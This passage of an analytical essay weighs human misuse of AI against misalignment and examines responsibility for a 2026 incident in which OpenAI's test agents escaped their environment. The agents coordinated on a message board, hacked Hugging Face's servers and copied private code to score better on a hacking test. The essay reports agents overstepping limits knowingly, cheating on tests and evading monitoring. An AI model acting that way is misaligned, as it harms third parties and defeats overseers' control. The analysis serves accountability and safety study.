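The order in the last row could easily change. If the effort cut misalignment risk by 4% instead of 2%, it would remove 0.04 points of extinction risk, and misalignment would come first. Nobody can measure the effect of safety work precisely enough to distinguish 2% from 4%. The result in the row above is much more robust, because the effort would have to cut misalignment risk by more than 30% to change the order.

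Work to reduce one risk can also increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential techniques for aligning AI plausibly make misuse easier. In the example, a rise in human-caused risk from 6% to just 6.04% would cancel the entire reduction in catastrophic risk achieved by work on misalignment.

Counting permanent disasters other than extinction can also change which risk is larger. Suppose a sixth of the human-caused catastrophes ended in a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. This would add 1.0 percentage points to the 0.3%, and people would be the greater existential risk, at 1.3% compared with 1.0% for machines.

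The ranking also depends on how one classifies mixed cases. Suppose a company in a hurry releases a badly tested system, and the system causes a disaster by pursuing an unintended aim. In the example, this falls under misalignment. Someone could insist on calling it human-caused because people built the system and chose to release it, and people would then account for all 8%. But this is the responsibility version of the claim, not a ranking of the risks, and no evidence about their size could count against it.

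### What 272 experts said

Real figures come mostly from asking experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can then revise their own.

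The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

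| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The risks from people seem slightly larger, since weapons and power centralization both rank above misalignment. But the misalignment figure falls within the 95% confidence intervals for both weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%). The top risk in the table, dangerous capabilities, can't be assigned to either side, because Saeri and colleagues define it to include mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Competitive dynamics is a structural risk that could lead to misuse or misalignment.

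Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, and misalignment was not among the five most common choices. This is better evidence that experts worry more about people than machines, although their worry may reflect how likely a risk is, how bad it would be or how much they have read about it lately.

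The survey is much less useful for judging which risk would be worse. Its "catastrophic" category includes both a cyberattack that cost just over $100 billion and the death of everyone on Earth. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, which is on the same level as a million deaths, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The percentages may also be too high. The experts were not practised forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but their threshold for a catastrophe was far higher, such as 800 million deaths.

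### How wording changes the answers

An older survey shows how easily such numbers change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey's forecasts are now out of date, but it asked about both risks.

In one part of their survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were false information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). This list closely resembles the human-agency account. But Grace and colleagues note that they can't tell whether a researcher found a development concerning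 because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

Another part covered extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. One group of 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause such an outcome. A separate group of 661 gave a median of 10% that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause it. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The same gap appeared in 2022, so it was probably not due to chance. If mentioning loss of control can double the answer, a difference of a few points between misuse and misalignment is very weak evidence that one risk is larger.

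Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used a slightly altered version of the first question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%.

People also use estimates of this kind to support claims that the estimates can't establish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a broad consensus about misaligned AI, and bases this partly on an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. As quoted, the estimate doesn't specify a cause, so it could also cover a catastrophe caused by a dictator with obedient AI.

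Some of the disagreement may come from different expectations about what AI will be like. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. People in the first tended to believe that future AI systems will be tools without goals, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Someone in the first cluster will rank misalignment low almost automatically, without comparing it with other risks.

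Most of these experts (63%) had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the third step of the machine-agency argument, or had only heard of it. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that AI safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might change some minds, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so unfamiliarity may not be why the others are less worried. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part.

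### Counting risks and incidents

One could try to avoid opinion by counting how many risks have each cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers collected from existing lists, and it records the cause of each. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the cause is "human" or "AI" depending on whose decision or action produces the risk, and "other" if it is something else or unclear. A 2025 update of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

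| Risk | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 9% | 72% | 18% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Power centralization | 72% | 4% | 23% |
| Unfair discrimination | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| All listed risks | 39% | 41% | 20% |

The bottom row can't settle whether the danger is people or machines, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as the original document worded it. The row on discrimination shows the problem. Critics who write about discriminatory software mostly blame the companies and agencies behind it, but Slattery and colleagues counted AI as the cause when a document used a phrase such as "the model generates", even if the writer held developers ultimately responsible. They renamed the category for causes from "actor" to "entity" after one expert objected that people use guns to kill people, but guns are not actors.

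The first version of the repository attributed 51% of its risks to AI and 34% to humans. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* jokingly took this to mean that "it's the machine's fault". The later figures are nearly even because the collection of documents grew, not because machines became less dangerous. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

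Even if every entry were coded perfectly, the database wouldn't show the size of a risk, because it counts each entry once. Exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the risks in the 2025 update and misalignment 7%, which measures how often people write about each. Slattery and colleagues say that the database doesn't convey how likely or how harmful each risk is.

Counts of past incidents have a similar problem. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, writes that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The database relies on members of the public submitting media reports, so it grows when more people use AI and when journalists take more interest. It also consists mostly of harms that happen often, so it is little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe, which is rare.

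In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) add that AI changes too quickly for past incidents alone to show what harm to expect. They looked instead at which risks 200 large companies publicly acknowledge. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, while almost no company of any kind acknowledged power centralization. Companies' statements are therefore a poor guide to the size of either risk.

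### A long record and no second try

The main argument for ranking human misuse of AI as the larger risk is historical. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects through famine, camps and mass shootings, and they organized the killing with filing cabinets and telephones. No misaligned system has caused anything comparable. We also don't need a theory about future machines to believe that people would do such things again with better tools.

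This is a very strong argument about catastrophes, but it doesn't settle the question of extinction. No tyrant has come close to killing everyone, and none seems to have wanted to. The historical record also comes from a world in which rulers needed other people's cooperation, and AI-enabled coups are frightening because they might remove that need. Neither power centralization nor misalignment has a historical base rate, which is why Saeri and colleagues' survey found more disagreement about them than about risks such as cybercrime.

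The main argument for putting misalignment first is that the lack of a track record is not evidence that the risk is small. Under a rough statistical rule, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hundred safe trials would still allow a failure rate of about 3%. People have never run a system capable enough to defeat every attempt to stop it, so *n* is zero and the rule gives no upper limit.

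People may also get only one chance to make an AI system safe. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. When a plane crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. If an AI system could prevent people from correcting it, they could not apply the lessons of its first serious failure. The safeguards would have to work the first time, without having been tested on the actual system.

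Such a moment may not arrive all at once. Developers are already catching AI systems that cheat, hide what they have done or break into other people's computers, and each case is a chance to improve the next system. If capability rises gradually enough, people may get hundreds of tries before the one that matters. But a system might behave well only while it would lose a fight, and nobody knows how much of what people learned from weaker systems would then apply to it.

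We might not get a second try after an engineered pandemic or an unremovable dictatorship either. So this argument is a good reason to take misalignment seriously before there is a record of it causing harm, but it isn't enough on its own to rank misalignment above those risks.

### Noema's case for present risks

Some people would settle the matter by dealing with present harms first. In their 2023 Noema essay, the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction and that some research on this risk is worthwhile. They deny that the risk should be a global priority, for three reasons.

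Attention is limited, since governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study everything. Richards and his co-authors think that prioritizing existential risk may hinder work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true".

Proponents of this account also expect plenty of warning. A species usually causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting it, or by changing its environment. AI can do none of these on its own, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. People could intervene at each of these "checkpoints". Until then, a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed us and try to keep us alive.

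Their third reason is a comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it outweighs every other problem and would justify almost any measure to prevent it. People don't reason this way about asteroids, and they spend relatively little on guarding against them.

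The comparison with Pascal is a fair answer to anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by infinity. But in the invented example, misalignment ranked first for extinction with ordinary, finite numbers. People disagree about whether a real estimate would be tiny, and the Noema essay's case that it would be depends mostly on the checkpoints.

The strongest reply is that those checkpoints help only if people recognise them as warnings and are willing to stop, and a factory's owner would probably welcome its automation. A misaligned system that needed people would have strong reason to be useful to them until it no longer needed them. The mutual dependence that Richards and his co-authors find reassuring could therefore make each checkpoint easier to pass.

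One of their own examples also supports the other side. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere in ways that are thought to have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species. They rightly use this to show that extinction doesn't require superior intelligence. But it also shows that something can destroy most of the life around it just by growing, without any hostility, which is close to what proponents of the machine-agency account fear.

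The supposed asymmetry isn't convincing either. If attention is finite, researchers can't spend the same hours on both present harms and alignment. Some work helps with both, such as detecting manipulation by AI systems, which the essay recommends. People whom AI is harming today deserve help in any case, but that isn't evidence about the size of the risk from misaligned AI.

### Rankings that the evidence supports

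The evidence is clearly better for the risk from people than for the risk from machines. The risk from people is also more immediate, at least for serious harm short of extinction, because people already do such harm and better AI will make some of it easier.

The gap in timing between the two risks looks smaller than it did. Brookings gave misalignment a low priority in 2025 partly because it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. But Saeri and colleagues, in their study of large companies, report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Any argument that misalignment is still decades away needs to account for that trend.

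The experts surveyed rate a catastrophe caused by people as slightly more likely than one caused by misaligned AI, but the difference is too small to support a confident ranking. The surveys also don't support the stronger claim that misalignment is too unlikely to matter.

Nobody has data on which catastrophe would be worse, so the comparison rests on argument. A misalignment catastrophe seems more likely to kill everyone, because a human ruler wants subjects and a machine may have no use for them. Which poses the larger existential risk overall also depends on how likely a permanent dictatorship is, and estimates of that are at least as shaky as the judgment about extinction.

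Hardly any evidence supports ranking the risks by how easy they are to reduce. In the AI Impacts survey, 57% of researchers thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI, but that doesn't show whether it is harder than restraining a government. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". In their results, pragmatic efforts cut the chance of catastrophe by a little under half for both weapons and misalignment, and by about two-fifths for power centralization. These cuts may partly reflect how high each figure was to begin with, and the experts weren't asked directly how easy each risk would be to reduce. Still, the differences between the cuts are far smaller than the fivefold difference in the invented example, and someone who wants to spend almost the whole budget on people would need to show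 a difference of about that size.

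## How to assign responsibility after an AI incident

The responsibility version of the human-agency account holds that people must answer for what AI systems do. It would fail if a system did harm that nobody who built or ran it could have foreseen or prevented. This may have happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it or noticed while it was happening.

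After an incident like this, people want to know what caused the harm, who must answer for it, and what would prevent a repeat. The first two questions are easy to confuse because "responsible" can refer to either. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that, according to OpenAI, two of its models "were responsible for the cyberattack". A storm can be responsible for a flooded cellar in that sense, because it caused the damage, but it cannot be held to account.

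American law separates finding the cause of a plane crash from deciding who pays for it. The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause and recommends changes. A court decides claims for damages, and the people suing may not use the board's conclusions as evidence.

### Blaming nobody, or the nearest person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will sometimes do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He thought it fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict what it will do and have some control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition because they decided how it works. But a machine that learns acts on rules it has picked up from experience, which its maker didn't write and may be unable to read. Matthias concluded that society must either give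 up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

One reply is that people still control whether to run a machine they can't predict. Someone who keeps a tiger doesn't know whom it will bite, but does know that tigers are dangerous. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, and it gets weaker the more warnings there were.

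In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described a different mistake, in which people blame the nearest human for a system's failure even though that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

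After the Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But she wasn't the one who had switched off the emergency brake, and Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always worked, which people are known to do badly.

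### From the first warning to the last model

The agents at OpenAI were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Companies run such tests before releasing a model to find out what safeguards it needs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked under weaker safeguards than the company's public products. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, and the numbers of agents come from METR.

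| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Carried on |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 4–6 | An internal service crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and added protections |
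| July 7 | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents left their test environment. About 1,200 communicated with each other, and about 700 joined the intrusion into Hugging Face | Did not notice the intrusion |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–21 | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |
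| July 23–29 | | Reported the models shut down, then found one more version running and shut it down on July 29 |

The damage was fairly small. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code to get better results on their test. OpenAI has since looked for similar cases in its earlier work. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that, as of its September update, the company had notified dozens of outside parties and found 53 instances of agents posting users' images on image-hosting sites.

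### Ordinary failures or misaligned actions

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing about these 64 days was mysterious. OpenAI saw something wrong in May, looked into an alert in June, found a serious compromise in early July, and restarted the tests two days later. In a longer report, Nguyen, Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar call such cases "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. They see no evidence that the agents would have been impossible to control.

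Nguyen and colleagues worry most about the investigations. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident, and much of what they say publicly is about rogue agents. Negligence usually depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it. If investigators start by asking why the model behaved so strangely, they help the company argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so Nguyen and colleagues want them to start with what managers decided.

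The public record gives Nguyen and colleagues some support. Almost everything outsiders know comes from OpenAI, from Hugging Face, or from the investigators OpenAI let in, who did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Outsiders have therefore read over a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning but hardly anything about the managers'. Nguyen and colleagues also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, though how significant that is depends on why the company fired them.

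OpenAI describes the same events as a case of misalignment, in which the agents took actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It calls the incident a warning shot because agents can now do dangerous things "that no human directed". OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that had turned to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

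OpenAI also says in its account that the incident should never have occurred and that weaknesses in its own response contributed, although a suspicious reader could take that change as an attempt to move the blame from the company's security to its software. Misalignment would not be a very good defence anyway, because a company that knows its models cheat has less excuse for leaving them unwatched than one that believes they follow instructions. OpenAI's technical report describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem, found in every current leading model, on which the company itself published work a decade ago.

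Nguyen and colleagues also sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. They write that OpenAI's tests "allowed" the agents to access the open web. OpenAI failed to prevent this, but the agents didn't have permission, and OpenAI had set up controls to keep them in. Nguyen and colleagues also list the 1,200 communicating agents under June 27, but METR counted them in the week of the breach. The earlier date makes the decision not to stop in June look worse than it was.

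A failed safeguard explains a disaster only together with the danger it was meant to stop. Someone who finds a floodgate open after a flood still needs to know why the river rose. Nguyen and colleagues say that outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", which is true in the sense that people built and ran everything involved. But nobody decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face, so a list of human decisions can't by itself explain why they did.

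Language affects how people assign blame. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes researchers at OpenAI who "conducted a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards". In this description the researchers act and fail to contain the models, whereas in NPR's version the models act. Both can be true, but whom a reader blames would probably depend on which one they saw.

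Still, a writer can say "rogue" without excusing anybody. Toh (2026) uses the word in the title of *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* and then asks the government to evaluate "systemic failures". A worse mistake is to conclude that misalignment doesn't exist just because the term can serve as an excuse. Gravestein, in *The great misalignment*, doesn't believe that misalignment is "a real thing", because the term moves accountability from the maker to the technology. He points out that when a toaster catches fire, we call it a faulty product rather than saying it is out of line with human values.

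The toaster is a good example, but it undermines his argument. Calling a toaster faulty has never excused its manufacturer. Engineers have to find the fault to prevent the next fire, and finding it strengthens the customer's claim for a refund. If misalignment is a kind of fault, then finding it in a model should likewise strengthen claims against the model's maker.

### Taking away one cause at a time

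One way to find out what caused the breach is to ask, for each factor, whether the breach would have happened without it. The factors that stand out are the reduced safeguards, the decisions not to stop, and the models' tendency to cheat.

OpenAI has some evidence about the safeguards from an evaluation it built after the incident, which measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold drop would reduce the number of agents that joined the intrusion from 700 to seven.

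The real effect of production settings might have been larger, because agents drew each other in, and with so few willing to break the rules, the others might have had no group to join. But a single agent started the main message board, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If a company makes a dangerous act a hundred times rarer and then runs a hundred times as many agents, it should expect the act about as often as before. So the breach would probably not have happened in July under production settings, but those settings would have suppressed the tendency without removing it.

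OpenAI had a reason to turn off the filters that stop a model from hacking, since they would defeat the purpose of a test that measures how well it can hack. Leaving off the monitors that read a model's written reasoning seems the hardest omission to justify. The same reason doesn't apply to them, because watching a model needn't lower its score, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

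But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. Staff looked into the alert of June 27 and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Earlier monitoring might well have prevented the breach if that rule had been in place, but with the judgement staff applied in June, it might only have produced another alert that didn't stop the test.

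If OpenAI had stopped the tests on June 27 or not resumed them on July 7, the breach would not have happened when it did, even with the same weak safeguards. It might still have happened later, depending on how OpenAI used the time. The leaders in charge of the response in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating, so they would have been preparing for the wrong problem. If they hadn't learned this during the pause, the breach could have happened in August instead.

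Finally, if OpenAI had made all the same decisions but its models had given up when they couldn't solve a task honestly, there would have been no breach and little to raise an alert about. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents' persistence was therefore a large part of the problem. METR and Redwood Research found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, which counts against Gyges's view that systems told to hack had made a reasonable mistake. Other agents on the same test refused, one of them because this was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

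Each of the three factors was therefore necessary, or close to it, for this breach. Anyone who names just one as *the* cause does so for another reason, such as wanting to sue somebody or improve the next model.

The factors also influenced each other. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available. During a training run that contributed to this model, its agents increasingly communicated without permission and probed for hidden files and the limits of their tools. The training process rewarded some of the probing, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do such things later. If someone had stopped the work in late May, the model OpenAI tested in July might have behaved better.

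This is probably the best evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that OpenAI's inaction helped produce the misalignment as well as leaving it uncontained. But the evidence comes from studying why the model behaved as it did. An investigator who followed their advice too strictly and looked only at management might have missed it.

OpenAI's managers can't be the whole explanation either. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models at Anthropic also got out of internal testing and hacked companies. Matias and Zhang add that once the Hugging Face breach was public, developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Different people ran those tests. A shared way of training models could explain these incidents, and so could a race that leaves too little time for checking.

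### Is safety a property of the model?

Nguyen and colleagues borrow part of their argument from *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Its main example is phishing, where a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud because the difference depends on what the person does with the email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can misuse, and that defences belong mostly in the systems around the model.

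The hundredfold drop fits this conclusion because it shows how much the surroundings changed the behaviour. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar also calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer to read about it in the dry style of a crash report.

But the original argument was about misuse, and nobody misused these models. The email writer lacks the context it would need to refuse, while many of the agents at OpenAI had that context, wrote down that the attack was out of bounds, and went ahead. Which model was running also seems to have mattered. OpenAI's internal research model drove the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the same test, played a smaller part. This comparison is only rough without the number of agents that ran on each model.

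*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues more modestly that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. OpenAI's response to the breach follows this fairly closely. It is extending its monitoring, isolating its test computers better, and setting clearer rules about who can stop a run. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Using both kinds of measures means OpenAI does not have to rely solely on never leaving another gap in the system, or solely on training that nobody knows how to make fully reliable.

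### Who has to answer

None of this changes the answer to the second question very much. OpenAI was both developer and operator. It trained the models, chose the test, set the safeguards, received the alerts and restarted the work. The AI scholar Kate Crawford, quoted by Fortune (2026), describes a "shell game" in which designer, deployer, business client and user each suggest that another may be responsible, and calls the result "accountability laundering". OpenAI could not shift responsibility this way because it held nearly all the roles. Doing so will be easier when one company's model misbehaves inside another company's product.

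Matthias's responsibility gap hardly applies in this case. Holding people responsible usually requires them to foresee only the kind of harm, not the details. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent would target Hugging Face on a particular day in July, but by July 7 staff had seen agents get onto the internet without permission and take control of an internal service. An attack on an outside company was a further step in the same direction. The breach therefore doesn't refute the responsibility version. Matthias would have a better case in the first days of May, before anyone had noticed anything odd.

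Even then, OpenAI knew that models cheat. A harder case would be one in which a careful company had no warning of the harm it caused. Lawmakers can still make somebody pay. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying existing American law on unusually dangerous activities, under which a victim needn't prove carelessness. That would settle who compensates the victim, though it wouldn't show that anyone had done wrong.

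Criminal law has a more obvious gap. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website isn't enough for the crime, because "it's that you knowingly hack a website". If a person had done what the agents did, there would probably have been a suspect. The agents knew they were hacking, to the extent that they can know anything, but the law can't charge them, and the people at OpenAI apparently didn't know about the Hugging Face hack until July 20.

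Hugging Face, the victim, seems to have wanted redress more than a conviction. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even so, a few days later he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

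Deciding who inside the company is responsible is harder, and Elish's warning applies here. The person on call on June 27 is the easiest to blame, and did make a poor decision, at least in hindsight. But another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, and its warning hadn't reached the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. OpenAI's promise of clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run suggests that the old rules were unclear. If so, the people who left them unclear are more responsible than the person on call.

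Programmers could be blamed for what other people did. *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* rightly says that "The AI did it" is no defence, and that a machine's autonomy may complicate questions of cause and foresight but excuses no one from reasonable care. It then suggests that any guilt probably starts with the programmers. Some of them may deserve blame, but the people who wrote a model's training code may not be the ones who restarted its tests after a compromise.

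Blaming an incident on a rogue agent would protect the people involved. This reverses what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a failure and so protects the machine. An AI model is easy to blame because it can't hire a lawyer or tell a journalist what its managers knew.

Some duties, such as disclosing an incident promptly, don't depend on the model's behaviour. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept an earlier incident to itself and then described it as a "misalignment". Misalignment may explain why agents took over the forum, but it doesn't explain why the public didn't hear about it for weeks.

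### The Pope on legal persons

A change in the law could blur who is answerable more thoroughly than the word "rogue" can. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). In May, he had called for more oversight of military AI so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices" (Washington Examiner, *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech*, 2026).

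The history of companies gives some support to his warning. People can sue a company because it is a legal person, but its owners usually lose no more than they invested. Businesses sometimes place a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets, so that a successful lawsuit recovers very little. If an AI agent could be the legal person that committed the breach, its developer would have a similar opportunity to shield its assets, and the agent would have even less money to pay damages.

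Some people who would treat an AI agent as a culprit would also hold its maker responsible. *Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?*, a post from the summer's debate, recommends taking away OpenAI's computer chips or seriously threatening to. It also recommends "black boxes" for all training runs and "habeas corpus for robots", a form of legal protection for the machines. A commenter doubts that cross-examining a model would achieve much, because it may have no access to the truth about its past intentions.

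The post is right that the two kinds of responsibility don't logically exclude each other. Courts can convict an employee and fine the employer for the same act. The Pope spoke only of a risk, and its size would depend on what personhood included. A rule against mistreating AI systems would not weaken Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI, but if a rule made the agents liable in OpenAI's place, Hugging Face would have to sue software that has no assets.

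## How to check whether both accounts can be true

The break-in at Hugging Face required both models that cheated and managers who left them running. If a catastrophe had the same two causes, critics of the managers and critics of the models would both be right. The root-cause version of the human-agency account also traces the misalignment itself to people's incentives.

### A gamble with other people's lives

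The machine-agency argument has always depended on people, because somebody has to deploy the unsafe system. Usually they are said to do so because they can't see that it is unsafe. But in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist, Krueger writes that many people might knowingly deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

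Someone who takes this gamble weighs a fortune against a 1% chance of their own death. Climbers on Mount Everest accept roughly that risk with no fortune to gain. But the gamble also exposes the other eight billion people to the same 1% chance, which means 80 million expected deaths, and they get nothing in return. The overall risk grows as more people take the gamble. If ten people each deploy such a system, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred people, it is about 63%.

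Krueger uses the example to answer people who think that humans using AI as a tool would stay in control of it. The example fits the human-agency account equally well, because the catastrophe happens only if someone is greedy enough to deploy the system and the system then escapes control. Calling it purely human or purely mechanical ignores one of those causes.

### Does the profit motive produce the danger?

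In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lovely (2024) explains why companies would take such a gamble. Companies that maximise profit impose risks on a public that never agreed to bear them. They cut corners on safety to win customers from each other. As AI systems improve, market pressure will probably also push companies to give those systems more power and autonomy.

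Lovely's example is Google's response to Microsoft's AI-powered Bing in 2023. Google declared a "code red", "recalibrated" how much risk it would accept, and rushed out its chatbot Bard despite objections from staff, some of whom had called it "a pathological liar". Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who doubts that intentions matter much under intense competition. If Hendrycks is right, replacing reckless executives with conscientious ones wouldn't help much.

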